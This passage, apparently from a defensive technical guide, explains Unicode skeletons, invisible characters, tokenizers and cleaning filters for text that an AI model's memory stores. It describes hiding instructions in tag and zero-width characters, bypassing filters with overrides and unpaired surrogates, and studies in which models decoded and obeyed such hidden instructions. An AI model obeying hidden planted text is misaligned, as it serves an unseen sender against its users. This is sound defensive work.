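2. Move combining marks back behind their letters, since reversing a piece of text puts them in front.
3. Replace brackets and similar characters with their mirror images wherever display software would mirror them.
4. Compute the internalSkeleton of the result.

The Unicode Consortium illustrates the steps with two strings that look alike in a left-to-right paragraph. Both contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot above it, but the dots are different characters, called sin dot and holam:

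| Stage | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| In memory | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Α, shin, holam, `>`, 1 |
| In display order | Latin A, 1, `<`, sin dot, shin | Greek Α, 1, `>`, holam, shin |
| Marks behind letters | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, sin dot | Greek Α, 1, `>`, shin, holam |
| Mirrored | no change | Greek Α, 1, `<`, shin, holam |
| internalSkeleton | A, l, `<`, shin, combining dot above | A, l, `<`, shin, combining dot above |

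In a right-to-left paragraph, the same two strings look different, and their RTL skeletons differ as well.

The reordering has to come first because the deletion removes the controls that influence the order. The look-up can also change a character's direction, as the Consortium warns. For example, the table maps the Arabic letter alef (U+0627), a vertical stroke, to a Latin l. If the look-up came first, a right-to-left letter would become a left-to-right one, and the algorithm would compute the wrong order.

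The meaning of "skeleton" has changed twice. In version 14.0 it meant the three steps without deletion. In the 2023 draft it meant the four steps now called internalSkeleton, and bidiSkeleton was a separate function for text in mixed directions. The current text defines skeleton(X) as bidiSkeleton(LTR, X), which includes reordering. The Consortium prefers bidiSkeleton with the actual direction when software knows it, and keeps skeleton for when it doesn't and for compatibility with the older definitions.

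### The example string

In the example string, the right-to-left override makes display software treat l, a and P as right-to-left letters until the closing control. bidiSkeleton therefore reverses them before the look-up. The table shows invisible characters as code points in square brackets:

| Stage | internalSkeleton | bidiSkeleton(LTR) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 𝐏аy[200B][202E]laP[202C] limit 10⁵[E0074][E0065][E0061] | the same |
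| Display order | not computed | 𝐏аyPal limit 10⁵, plus any invisible characters that the software keeps |
| First NFD | no change | no change |
| Deletion | 𝐏аylaP limit 10⁵ | 𝐏аyPal limit 10⁵ |
| Look-up | PaylaP lirnit lO⁵ | PayPal lirnit lO⁵ |
| Second NFD | no change | no change |

Python's standard library can't compute display order, but for this string it is enough to reverse three characters by hand:

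```
displayed = s[:5] + s[5:8][::-1] + s[8:]
internal_skeleton(displayed) == "PayPal lirnit lO\u2075"    # True
"PayPal" in internal_skeleton(s)                            # False
"PayPal" in internal_skeleton(displayed)                    # True
```

This is the first operation so far that lets the filter for "PayPal" find the name. It also corrupts the rest of the text, which is harmless when the output is used only as a comparison key.

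The results depend on the table. The 18.0 text itself confirms that Cyrillic а becomes a and that 1 becomes l. The superscript five stays only if the table has no entry for it. A developer can check this against the final data files for 18.0, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026), after loading them into `table`:

```
"\u2075" in table    # if False, the superscript stays as it is
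```

The skeleton also depends on paragraph direction. If a Hebrew-language mail program shows the example string in a right-to-left paragraph, the bidirectional rules put the name on the right, and bidiSkeleton(RTL) gives "lirnit lO⁵ PayPal". A search for "PayPal" succeeds in either direction, but a comparison of whole strings does not.

The software also has to reorder the text before splitting it into words. If a filter extracts "laP" first, the override character is left in another piece, and no later step reverses the letters.

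### A shortcut that fails

To save time, the standard lets software skip computing the display order of some strings. The test uses the bidi class, a property that records how each character behaves in mixed-direction text. Latin and Cyrillic letters have class L, Hebrew letters have R and Arabic letters have AL. According to the Unicode Consortium, if the direction is left-to-right (LTR) and the string has no characters of class R or AL, bidiSkeleton equals internalSkeleton, so software can skip the reordering. The 2023 draft already contained this rule.

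The example string meets the condition:

```
{unicodedata.bidirectional(c) for c in s}
# {'L', 'BN', 'RLO', 'PDF', 'WS', 'EN'}, in some order
```

The fast path therefore gives its skeleton as "PaylaP lirnit lO⁵", while the full procedure gives "PayPal lirnit lO⁵". Under the published rules, the fast path is wrong here because it checks only each character's own class, and an override makes the algorithm treat Latin letters as class R.

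The same reasoning turns up other exceptions:

- A right-to-left embedding (U+202B) or isolate (U+2067) can move punctuation. Inside an embedding, "abc!" appears as "!abc".
- Arabic-Indic digits have a class of their own, AN. If a string contains the digits for 1 and 2 with an underscore between them, display software swaps the digits, even in a left-to-right paragraph without any Arabic letter.

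The right-to-left mark (U+200F) causes no such error, because it has class R itself and so switches the fast path off.

The Consortium may have been thinking of identifiers, which normally can't contain overrides. But it mentions the absence of such controls only later, as an extra condition for a further simplification. The digits are a problem even for identifiers, since a name can contain both digits and an underscore.

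A safer condition adds the missing classes:

```
risky = {"R", "AL", "AN", "RLE", "RLO", "RLI"}
any(unicodedata.bidirectional(c) in risky for c in s)    # True: compute display order
```

This still skips the reordering for nearly all English email. The published condition also wrongly skips it for the example string, which helps the sender because the filter then misses the disguised name.

### What libraries do

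The Unicode library ICU offers both functions, but their names are confusing. In ICU 78.2, as copied in Debian's *uspoof.cpp*, `uspoof_getSkeleton` converts text to NFD, skips default-ignorable characters, looks up the rest and applies NFD again. This is internalSkeleton, although the current standard uses "skeleton" for the version with reordering. ICU's ordinary test for look-alikes, `uspoof_areConfusable`, uses this function, so it finds no match between "PayPal" and the disguised name in the example string.

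`uspoof_getBidiSkeleton` does the reordering. It always computes display order first and has no fast path of its own, so it returns "PayPal" for the disguised name. It accepts LTR and RTL as directions but not FS.

In *uspoof.h*, the header file that documents these functions, Heninger (2008) recommends the bidirectional test whenever the paragraph direction is known. If names can appear in either direction, Heninger advises comparing LTR skeletons with each other and RTL skeletons with each other. Comparing an LTR skeleton with an RTL one can produce odd matches, such as "Mark_" with "_Mark".

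ICU also has a separate check, INVISIBLE, which according to the header flags strings with invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. But the code in Debian's copy looks only for the same non-spacing mark occurring twice in one run of marks, such as two acute accents on a letter. Zero-width spaces and tag characters aren't marks, so the example string passes. A message in variation selectors, which are marks, would fail only if it used the same selector twice in a run. ICU's CHAR_LIMIT check, which rejects characters outside a permitted set, is a better way to keep invisible characters out of names.

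Other libraries still follow the old definition. According to its source comments, the Rust library *simd-normalizer* (version 0.1.1, on Docs.rs) implements the UTS #39 skeleton. It applies NFD, then repeats the look-up and NFD until the result stops changing. It doesn't delete default-ignorable characters or compute display order, so the example string keeps its override and its hidden "tea".

The Python library confusable_homoglyphs does even less, because it only looks characters up. It can report the Cyrillic а as a look-alike, but it doesn't compute a skeleton, so it has no step that would remove an invisible character. paultendo found that django-registration, which handles sign-ups for websites, passes user names and email addresses to the library without normalizing them.

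| Operation | Default-ignorable characters | Name in the example string |
|---|---|---|
| Bare look-up, as with `fold` | kept | Pay[200B][202E]laP[202C] |
| Skeleton in Unicode 14.0; simd-normalizer 0.1.1 | kept | Pay[200B][202E]laP[202C] |
| internalSkeleton in 18.0; ICU's `uspoof_getSkeleton` | deleted | PaylaP |
| bidiSkeleton(LTR) in 18.0; ICU's `uspoof_getBidiSkeleton` with LTR | deleted after reordering | PayPal |

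The statement that invisible characters pass through the skeleton is therefore true for the first two rows and false for the others, except for blank characters without the default-ignorable property. Anyone who repeats it should name the version of the standard or the library. A developer who isn't sure what a library does can find out with two comparisons, where `skeleton` stands for the library's function:

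```
skeleton("a\u200Bb") == skeleton("ab")          # True if it deletes invisible characters
skeleton("\u202Eba\u202C") == skeleton("ab")    # True if it also computes display order
```

### Upgrades and stored keys

Upgrading the library that computes skeletons can change the skeletons of legitimate names. Suppose an assistant stores a skeleton for each of the user's contacts, including a Persian company whose name contains a non-joiner. A library that follows version 14.0 keeps the non-joiner in the skeleton. After an upgrade to a library that deletes it, the company's next email produces a different skeleton, and the assistant no longer recognises the sender.

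The Unicode Consortium requires software that stores skeletons to recompute them when it moves to a new Unicode version. Heninger recommends computing them at runtime instead of keeping a permanent database, because the confusables table changes often. Computing them each time should take very little time for a personal assistant with a few hundred contacts.

Even the newest function deletes characters only from the key. If the filter computes "PayPal lirnit lO⁵", asks the user and gets permission to store the email, the original text goes into memory. It still contains the override and the word "tea" in tag characters, and the model receives both when the assistant retrieves the entry.

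## What models and filters do with the characters that remain

After NFKC, the example string still contains a Cyrillic а, a reversed "Pal" and six invisible characters, including those that spell the hidden word "tea". A language model may ignore the hidden word or decode it, a keyword filter may miss a name, and a search index may file the text in the wrong place.

### How invisible characters become tokens

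Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes their ID numbers to the model. Many tokenizers work on UTF-8 bytes. Their vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values, and a learning algorithm adds longer tokens for sequences that are frequent in sample text, so a common word may be a single token while a rare one takes several. Such tokenizers can represent any text, because all text can be encoded as bytes.

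Such a tokenizer has no reason to drop an invisible character, which is a short sequence of bytes like any other:

| Character in the example string | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|
| zero-width space (U+200B) | E2 80 8B |
| right-to-left override (U+202E) | E2 80 AE |
| pop directional formatting (U+202C) | E2 80 AC |
| tag letter t (U+E0074) | F3 A0 81 B4 |
| tag letter e (U+E0065) | F3 A0 81 A5 |
| tag letter a (U+E0061) | F3 A0 81 A1 |

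These six characters account for 21 of the string's 43 bytes. In ByT5, a Google model that uses one token per byte, nearly half of the string's tokens therefore encode characters that no reader will see. Other tokenizers merge bytes that often occur together, so they may have a single token for the zero-width space, which is fairly common on the web, but need up to four for a tag letter.

The hidden message also survives as bytes that follow a regular pattern, which a model could learn from examples in its training data. The three tag letters share their first three bytes, and the last byte of each is the letter's ASCII code plus hexadecimal 40. A tokenizer without the 256 byte values in its vocabulary would destroy the message if it replaced every character outside that vocabulary with the same "unknown" token.

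*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 existing tokenizers. Eleven, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, keep zero-width characters as tokens, and ByT5's keeps each one as three bytes. Only the tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, two older multilingual models, remove or replace them. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, which leaves zero-width spaces in place, so the tokenizer presumably has another rule for zero-width characters. The comparison doesn't cover tag characters.

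The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, explains that their tokenizer uses NFC because NFKC loses information such as superscripts. A tokenizer that applied NFKC would change 10⁵ to 105 before the model received it, even if the memory store had preserved the superscript.

### When the search index and the model receive different text

A retrieval store usually involves two models with separate tokenizers. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, the list of numbers that the software searches, and the answering model receives the text of the passages that match best. If only one of the two tokenizers deletes invisible characters, the models process different versions of the same entry:

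| Embedding model's tokenizer | Answering model's tokenizer | Effect of hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| deletes it | keeps it | no effect on the search, but it reaches the answering model |
| keeps it | deletes it | may change which queries find the passage, but goes no further |
| keeps it | keeps it | may affect both the search and the answer |
| deletes it | deletes it | none |

mBERT is the multilingual version of Google's BERT, whose standard tokenizer removes format characters. Many embedding models, such as E5 and the English BGE models, derive from BERT, so the behavior in the first row is probably common. Embedding models built on newer language models are more likely to keep these characters.

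Suppose an email about a hotel booking ends with an instruction in tag characters. An embedding model of the first kind computes the same vector as it would without the instruction, so the passage ranks normally when the user asks about the hotel, and a developer who inspects only the search results will notice nothing odd. The software then copies the stored text, including the instruction, into the answering model's context.

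The `transformers` library makes it easy to check a tokenizer whose files are public:

```
from transformers import AutoTokenizer

def deletes(model_name, character):
    tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(model_name)
    return tok.tokenize("fun" + character + "ding") == tok.tokenize("funding")

deletes("intfloat/e5-base-v2", "\U000E0020")    # True if it deletes the tag space
```

A result of `False` means the tokenizer keeps the character or replaces it with something else, such as a space. Testing a zero-width space, a tag character and a variation selector separately is useful because a tokenizer may treat them differently. The test can't detect cleaning that a hosted service does before tokenization.

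### How well models understand altered text

Even without a hidden message, the remaining characters can make a text harder for a model to understand. To measure this, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, identical except for the tokenizer. They gave each model simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, first in ordinary text and then in altered versions. The table shows how much accuracy fell relative to the ordinary text, so a fall from 80% to 60% correct counts as 25%:

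| Alteration | Language | Average fall | Range across tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | English | 11% | 3% to 28% |
| Zero-width characters | Persian | 24% | 9% to 38% |
| Zero-width characters | Chinese | none | 14% gain to 13% fall |
| Styled letters, such as full-width or superscript | English | 59% | 9% to 67% |

Styled letters lowered accuracy far more than any other alteration in the table, and they are the only one that NFKC reverses. The model with XGLM's tokenizer, the only one of the 14 that applies NFKC, lost 9% of its accuracy, while every other model lost at least 58%. Persian spelling normally uses the zero-width non-joiner, and misplaced zero-width characters also disrupt how Persian letters join. In that test, accuracy fell least for the model with mBERT's tokenizer, which removes zero-width characters.

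The general-knowledge test has only 40 basic questions per language, so differences of a few points between tokenizers mean little. The models are also tiny by current standards, although the commercial-scale models tested were only modestly more robust.

This result supports applying at least NFKC's font and full-width mappings to text before storing it in memory. Those mappings would recover much of the lost accuracy without changing exponents.

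### Reverse CAPTCHA: do models follow hidden instructions?

A tokenizer that keeps tag characters gives the model access to a message hidden in them, but the model may not interpret it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The title refers to the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, reversed here because the machine can receive text that a person can't see.

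Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to reply with a particular wrong answer. An output counted as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. Half of the altered questions used tag characters, one per letter. The others used a binary code of two zero-width characters, with eight for each letter. The test also varied two other conditions:

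- **Hints.** The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, contained no hint, a list of the code points involved, or the full decoding rules. A fourth version combined the full rules with a more aggressive hidden instruction to ignore all previous ones.
- **Tools.** The model either could or couldn't run Python code.

Including repetitions and control questions without hidden text, this produced 8,308 outputs. Without tools or hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools alone, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. With both tools and hints, it reached 100% in some combinations.

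Averaged over both encodings and all hint levels, the effect of tools was large for four of the five models:

| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

In the outputs, models with tools typically wrote a short program to convert the invisible characters to ordinary letters, then followed the decoded instructions. Decoding is hard for a model to do token by token but trivial in Python.

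Compliance also depended on the encoding. With tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in the binary code. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the binary ones and almost none in tag characters. Graves concludes that the more effective encoding depends on which company made the model, perhaps because of the tokenizers, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, since it complied slightly more often with the binary code.

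The aggressive wording reduced compliance in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, and Graves suggests that these models learned in training to resist it. In Claude Sonnet 4, compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. That rise is hard to interpret because the aggressive wording always came with full decoding rules, while the milder wording sometimes came with weaker hints or none.

The figures without hints are the most relevant to an assistant's memory, because someone who sends an email doesn't control the system prompt. The realistic range in this test is therefore 0% to 11%, and the upper end applies only to assistants that can run code. The rates near 100% show that a model can decode the text when told how, as Graves acknowledges. The hidden instructions called for harmless one-word replies, and no test involved memory or more than one turn of conversation.

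Both companies have since released newer models, and the percentages may not apply to them. Better programming skills could make a model more likely to decode hidden text, while better training against planted instructions could make it less likely to obey. Graves published the test cases and scripts, so a developer can run them on a current model. Even if that model passes, stored text may still be a risk, because a memory entry can outlast the model that first processed it, and its hidden text may later reach a model that is better at decoding or has a code tool.

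Other researchers have found that invisible characters can also weaken the safety measures of language models.

### Tag characters that split words in phishing mail

Invisible characters can defeat a filter without carrying any message. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a large case that Microsoft's email security team found by accident while searching mail for tag characters that might hide instructions to AI assistants. The team's first rule matched any tag character and kept catching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, so the team excluded them.

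The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count later peaked at 2.37 million, fell almost to zero every weekend and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the matches came from senders that used finance-themed domain names and offered business loans and credit lines.

The messages that Microsoft examined contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag space (U+E0020) inside words such as "funding", which looked normal to the recipient but no longer matched a filter's keyword. The functions from the earlier sections show which operations repair the word:

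```
w = "fun\U000E0020ding"
"funding" in w                                   # False
"funding" in unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", w)    # False
"funding" in fold(w)                             # False
"funding" in internal_skeleton(w)                # True
```

Microsoft advises developers to "normalize before you match", meaning that they should remove or replace invisible characters before the comparison. NFC and NFKC don't do this, so a developer who takes "normalize" to mean Unicode normalization and runs NFKC will still miss a word that contains those characters.

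The trick did little to help these senders against Microsoft's own filters, which flagged over 99% of the messages using checks that didn't depend on finding the tag characters. These included the reputation of the sender, server and links, as well as classifiers trained on spam. The software can also turn a message into an image and recognise the visible text in it, which avoids the invisible characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that carried most of the mail, told Microsoft that its content checks give such messages the same verdict as ordinary ones.

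A filter on the memory write path often has much less information to use. A paragraph from a web page or shared document has no sending server to check, and the page may be on a respectable site that lets strangers post comments. If the only protection is a rule that holds back text containing "trusted source" or "PayPal", one invisible character inside the phrase lets the text through. The rule should therefore search a comparison key with invisible characters removed.

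Tag characters are also a useful warning in themselves. Microsoft found them very rare in legitimate email apart from the three flags, and most of the other harmless cases came from security tools, mailbox providers and researchers. A memory filter could hold back any entry with tag characters outside a valid flag with little disruption to ordinary users.

The same rule would work badly if applied to every unusual character. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, study watermarks that use homoglyphs and invisible characters to show a text's origin, so an innocent document may contain both. They also note that in 2025 two OpenAI models left narrow no-break spaces in long answers, which OpenAI described as a side effect of training.

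### Effects on search and retrieval

Search depends on the same text matching, so a disguised word can also hide a passage from the user. Keyword search normally treats "PаyPal" with a Cyrillic а as a different word from "PayPal", so a query for one won't find the other. Homoglyphs affect vector search less, because the rest of the passage still contributes to its meaning, but they can still make the results worse. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) reports an earlier finding that replacing 10% of a text's characters with homoglyphs changed its tokenization 70% of the time. The resulting vectors were also less useful for telling texts apart.

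Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured what cleaning does for a whole retrieval system. They built a collection of 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and planted instructions in many of them, using zero-width characters or various features of web pages. They then counted how often a language model followed an instruction from a page that the search had found:

| Where the instruction was | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All defences |
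|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |

The "all defences" column includes a rule requiring the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. Each type of cleaning worked almost only on the kind of hiding place it targeted, so a developer who cleans characters still has to deal with invisible page elements.

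Guo and Wei call the Unicode cleaning "normalization" and describe it as NFKC plus the removal of control characters. The improvement from 23.2% to 7.8% almost certainly comes from removing those characters, since NFKC keeps zero-width characters. The rates can't be compared with those in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, which used different models and planted text.

Cleaning only slightly worsened search results on harmless pages. Guo and Wei scored each search by the position of the first relevant result, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. HTML and Unicode cleaning together lowered the average score from 0.462 to 0.450. The share of questions that the system could answer dropped by about two percentage points. Unicode cleaning alone added five milliseconds to a typical response of about a second. It missed some disguised text inside code examples, perhaps because the software left code blocks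 untouched.

Zero-width characters can also get into an index without any attacker. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes cleaning a large collection of scanned books in which text-recognition software had inserted zero-width spaces inconsistently. The project stores the text in NFC without these spaces. To find duplicate passages, it makes a second version with NFKC, uniform quotation marks and no line breaks, but never stores this version or shows it to users. Deleting every zero-width space makes more sense in this collection, where they are unreliable, than it would in well-edited Thai or Khmer text.

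### Effects on classifiers, and whether cleaning repairs them

Microsoft considers trained classifiers a more valuable target for senders than keyword rules. A classifier that has learned to associate "funding" with spam may receive tokens for "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding" instead of that word.

The most detailed recent measurements concern classifiers that estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Filters that screen memory entries for planted instructions have a different task but work on tokens in much the same way. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested one such classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 59% when homoglyphs replaced 20% of the characters.

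In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine such detectors, altering human-written as well as machine-written texts. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a machine-written text as more machine-like than a human-written one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When only the machine-written text contained zero-width characters, one RoBERTa detector's score fell from 0.72 to about 0.02, which means it almost always ranked the machine-written text as more human-like.

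Other detectors failed in the opposite direction. One measures how predictable each word is. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of human texts with zero-width characters inserted. A screening filter on the memory write path could make either error, letting a disguised instruction through or holding back a harmless email because it contains zero-width characters left by software.

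Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts, mainly by deleting zero-width characters, replacing homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. For the zero-width insertions, this restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their normal performance. The false-alarm rate of the detector that had flagged 98% of human texts fell back to 1%. For homoglyphs, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level.

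The full Unicode confusables table did worse than the short one. It removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, against 61.8% for the short table's 47 pairs, but detection didn't recover, and four of the nine detectors raised more false alarms on unaltered human text. This is probably because the full table also changes ordinary letters, such as m to "rn", and "rneeting" is as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ordinary English as a word with a Cyrillic letter. Skeletons are therefore better used only for keyword and name comparisons, with the classifier given a copy of the text in which invisible characters are deleted and a small set of homoglyphs is replaced.

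The timing of the cleaning also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes another detector of machine-written text, with a cleaning procedure that replaces homoglyphs, removes accents and deletes all characters of class Cf. Its developers first cleaned both the training texts and the texts to be checked. They later found that cleaning at the time of use was an effective defence, but cleaning the training texts removed the disguised examples from which the detector could learn. They now clean only the texts to be checked. A developer who trains a filter for memory entries can do the same, provided that the cleaned version is used only for screening, since removing accents would turn "résumé" into "resume" in the stored text.

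## Removing the remaining characters, and the order of steps before storage

NFC and NFKC don't delete invisible characters, and the skeleton deletes them only from a comparison key, so a developer who wants them out of the stored text has to add a filter. A narrow filter misses some of these characters, while a broad one damages flags, Persian words and Japanese names. The filter also has to run after HTML escapes are decoded, because an escape such as `&#x200B;` is plain ASCII until a program decodes it into a zero-width space.

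### Four filters compared

The narrowest common filter deletes only characters in the tag block. Cisco published a short Python version and warned that it could also remove legitimate flag emojis. Of two broader filters, one deletes every character in category Cf and the other deletes every default-ignorable character. NFKC_Casefold combines the removal of default-ignorable characters with NFKC and case folding, which removes the difference between capital and small letters.

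| Filter | Deletes | Misses | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag block | U+E0000 to U+E007F | zero-width characters, bidirectional controls, variation selectors | flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Category Cf | assigned tag characters, zero-width characters, bidirectional controls | variation selectors, combining grapheme joiner, Hangul fillers, unassigned code points | the three flags, Persian spelling, joined emoji, the Quranic verse sign |
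| Default-ignorable | everything in the first two rows except the few visible Cf characters, plus what the Cf filter misses | blank Braille pattern, private-use characters, unusual spaces | the three flags, Persian spelling, joined emoji, emoji style, Japanese name variants |
| NFKC_Casefold | the same as the default-ignorable filter | blank Braille pattern, private-use characters | the same, plus exponents and capital letters |

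On the example string, the Cf filter and the default-ignorable filter give the same result. They differ if the sender hides "tea" in variation selectors instead of tag characters:

```
def drop_cf(text):
    return "".join(c for c in text if unicodedata.category(c) != "Cf")

def drop_di(text):
    return regex.sub(r"\p{Default_Ignorable_Code_Point}", "", text)

tea = "".join(chr(0xE00F0 + b) for b in b"tea")    # three variation selectors

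drop_cf(s) == drop_di(s)       # True
drop_cf("ok" + tea) == "ok"    # False: the selectors are still there
drop_di("ok" + tea) == "ok"    # True
```

The default-ignorable filter is the best starting point for stored text because it misses few characters, and a developer can list the ones it misses. Its damage is also easier to limit by adding exceptions for legitimate uses.

Some developers prefer to detect hidden text and leave deletion to others. Cisco also offers a rule for YARA, a tool that searches data for byte patterns. The rule reports text that contains more than ten characters whose UTF-8 bytes start with F3 A0. Those bytes cover U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, so the rule also detects long messages hidden in the 240 variation selectors in that range. However, the threshold misses short messages and can report harmless text. The hidden "tea" has only three such characters and passes, while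 two England flag emoji have twelve and trigger the rule.

### NFKC_Casefold

The Unicode Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers without regard to case. The operation replaces each character according to a data file that already combines the case folding, the compatibility mappings and the deletions, and then applies NFC. Python has no built-in version, but a short function comes close:

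```
def nfkc_casefold(text):
    text = drop_di(unicodedata.normalize("NFD", text))
    for _ in range(2):
        text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text.casefold())
    return text

nfkc_casefold(s) == "p\u0430ylap limit 105"    # True
```

The loop runs twice because case folding and normalization can each produce characters that the other must change. *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, explains that software must fold and normalize twice when it compares text by compatibility equivalence. For instance, the bold P in the example string has no lower-case mapping, so the first `casefold` leaves it unchanged. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary capital P, which the second `casefold` converts to p.

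NFKC_Casefold makes a good key for keyword rules and searches, but it would be a poor choice for stored text because it turns 10⁵ into 105 and removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish". German *Maße* ("dimensions") and *Masse* ("mass") both become "masse". It also doesn't replace the skeleton, because it leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged. Software shouldn't compute a skeleton from its output, because the look-up depends on the original capitals.

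### Deleting characters from UTF-16 text

Java, JavaScript and C# handle text as UTF-16, which uses 16-bit units. A code point above U+FFFF needs two units, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. The tag character U+E0001, for example, is the pair DB40 DC01. An unpaired surrogate isn't a character, but these languages allow one in a string.

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud division, shows how a sender can use this to get a tag character past a filter:

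| Stage | UTF-16 units | How Java reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Input | DB40 DB40 DC01 DC01 | an unpaired high surrogate, the tag character U+E0001, an unpaired low surrogate |
| After one deletion | DB40 DC01 | the tag character U+E0001 |

When the filter deletes a tag character between two unpaired surrogates, the surrogates join to form a new tag character. AWS recommends repeating the deletion until the text stops changing, and also deleting unpaired surrogates. It warns that Java applications that don't repeat the deletion are vulnerable.

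The warning is correct for a filter that keeps unpaired surrogates, since a sender can nest the pairs several layers deep. But a filter that deletes unpaired surrogates needs only one pass, because it keeps only complete characters, and joining complete characters can't form a new pair. The loop in AWS's recommended function is therefore harmless but unnecessary.

That function's more serious fault is that it tests for surrogates after cutting each code point down to 16 bits, which makes some complete characters look like surrogates. U+2D800, for instance, becomes D800. The function therefore deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. A developer can avoid this by testing the whole code point, as AWS's Python version does.

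Python strings are sequences of code points, so deleting one never joins two surrogates into one character, and AWS's Python code correctly uses a single pass. (The comment in that code starts with `//`, which Python rejects, and should start with `#`.) Unpaired surrogates can still get into a Python string, because JSON allows the escape `\uDB40` on its own and Python's JSON decoder accepts it. AWS removes these too, because many models can reconstruct a tag character from two adjacent surrogates.

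Replacing unpaired surrogates is safer than deleting them. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, warned the Unicode Consortium that filtering out malformed units is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting the replacement character U+FFFD. Deleting a surrogate joins the text on either side of it. If a surrogate separates "trus" from "ted", a keyword rule misses "trusted", and deleting the surrogate later restores the word. U+FFFD keeps the two parts separate and shows readers that something was wrong.

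Invisible characters pose the same risk, but replacing each one with a visible mark would add stray marks to ordinary text in Persian or with emoji. Software has to delete the unwanted ones before it runs its keyword rules.

### Joiners that spelling requires

Since version 15.0, the Unicode Consortium has excluded both joiners from its default set of characters for secure identifiers. Some languages need them for common words, so UTS #39 defines three contexts in which software may still allow them. The contexts refer to the virama, a sign in Indic scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

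| Character | Permitted context | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-joiner (U+200C) | between two letters that would otherwise connect | Persian for "a letter", which becomes "names of" without it |
| Non-joiner (U+200C) | after a letter and a virama, before another letter | Malayalam for "eyewitness", which is incorrect without it |
| Joiner (U+200D) | after a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows | the *Sri* in "Sri Lanka", in Sinhala |

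In the Persian word, the non-joiner is between the letters heh and alef. Heh normally connects to the next letter and alef to the previous one, so the first context applies and the filter keeps the character. An assistant that deleted it would store "names of" where the sender wrote "a letter".

The Sinhala *Sri* consists of the letter sha, a virama, a joiner, the letter ra and a vowel sign. According to the Unicode Consortium, removing the space from "Sri Lanka" leaves the name legible, but removing the invisible joiner changes the shape of the first syllable so much that the result is unacceptable.

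These contexts exclude the joiners and non-joiners that senders use to disguise words in European languages. Latin letters don't connect in the way the first context requires and have no virama, so the filter deletes a non-joiner in the middle of "PayPal" and a joiner between the n and the tilde of "contraseña". The checks take little time because joiners are rare in most text.

The contexts are too strict for some prose, because the Unicode Consortium wrote them for names in modern everyday use. They don't allow the joiner after heh in Islamic dates, the zero-width spaces in Thai and Khmer, or the joiners in emoji. The Consortium also says that a joiner before a virama makes a visible difference in some scripts, but it is unsure whether identifiers need that difference. It is better to keep such a joiner in stored text. A developer can add a rule for each language that the assistant's users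 write, such as keeping a zero-width space between two Khmer letters.

Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, but the context rules also allow one in many places where it usually makes no visible difference. A sender could hide data by writing a joiner for 1 and omitting it for 0, so a long article with 800 such places could hide 100 ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium suggests allowing the one necessary sequence and rejecting the others. Persian is less useful for hiding data because a misplaced non-joiner visibly breaks a word.

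### Permitted emoji sequences

The Unicode Consortium defines a tag sequence as an emoji, one or more tag characters and a closing tag (U+E007F), with at most 32 code points in all. A sequence that fits this pattern is well-formed. To be valid, it must also begin with the black flag, and its tags must spell an official region code, such as "usca" for California. The Consortium recommends only three valid sequences for general use, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

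The choice between these levels decides how much a sender can hide:

| What the filter permits | What one sequence can hide |
|---|---|
| Any well-formed sequence | up to 30 ASCII characters |
| Any valid flag | about 12 bits, since there are roughly 5,000 region codes |
| The three recommended flags | less than 2 bits, and the flag is visible |

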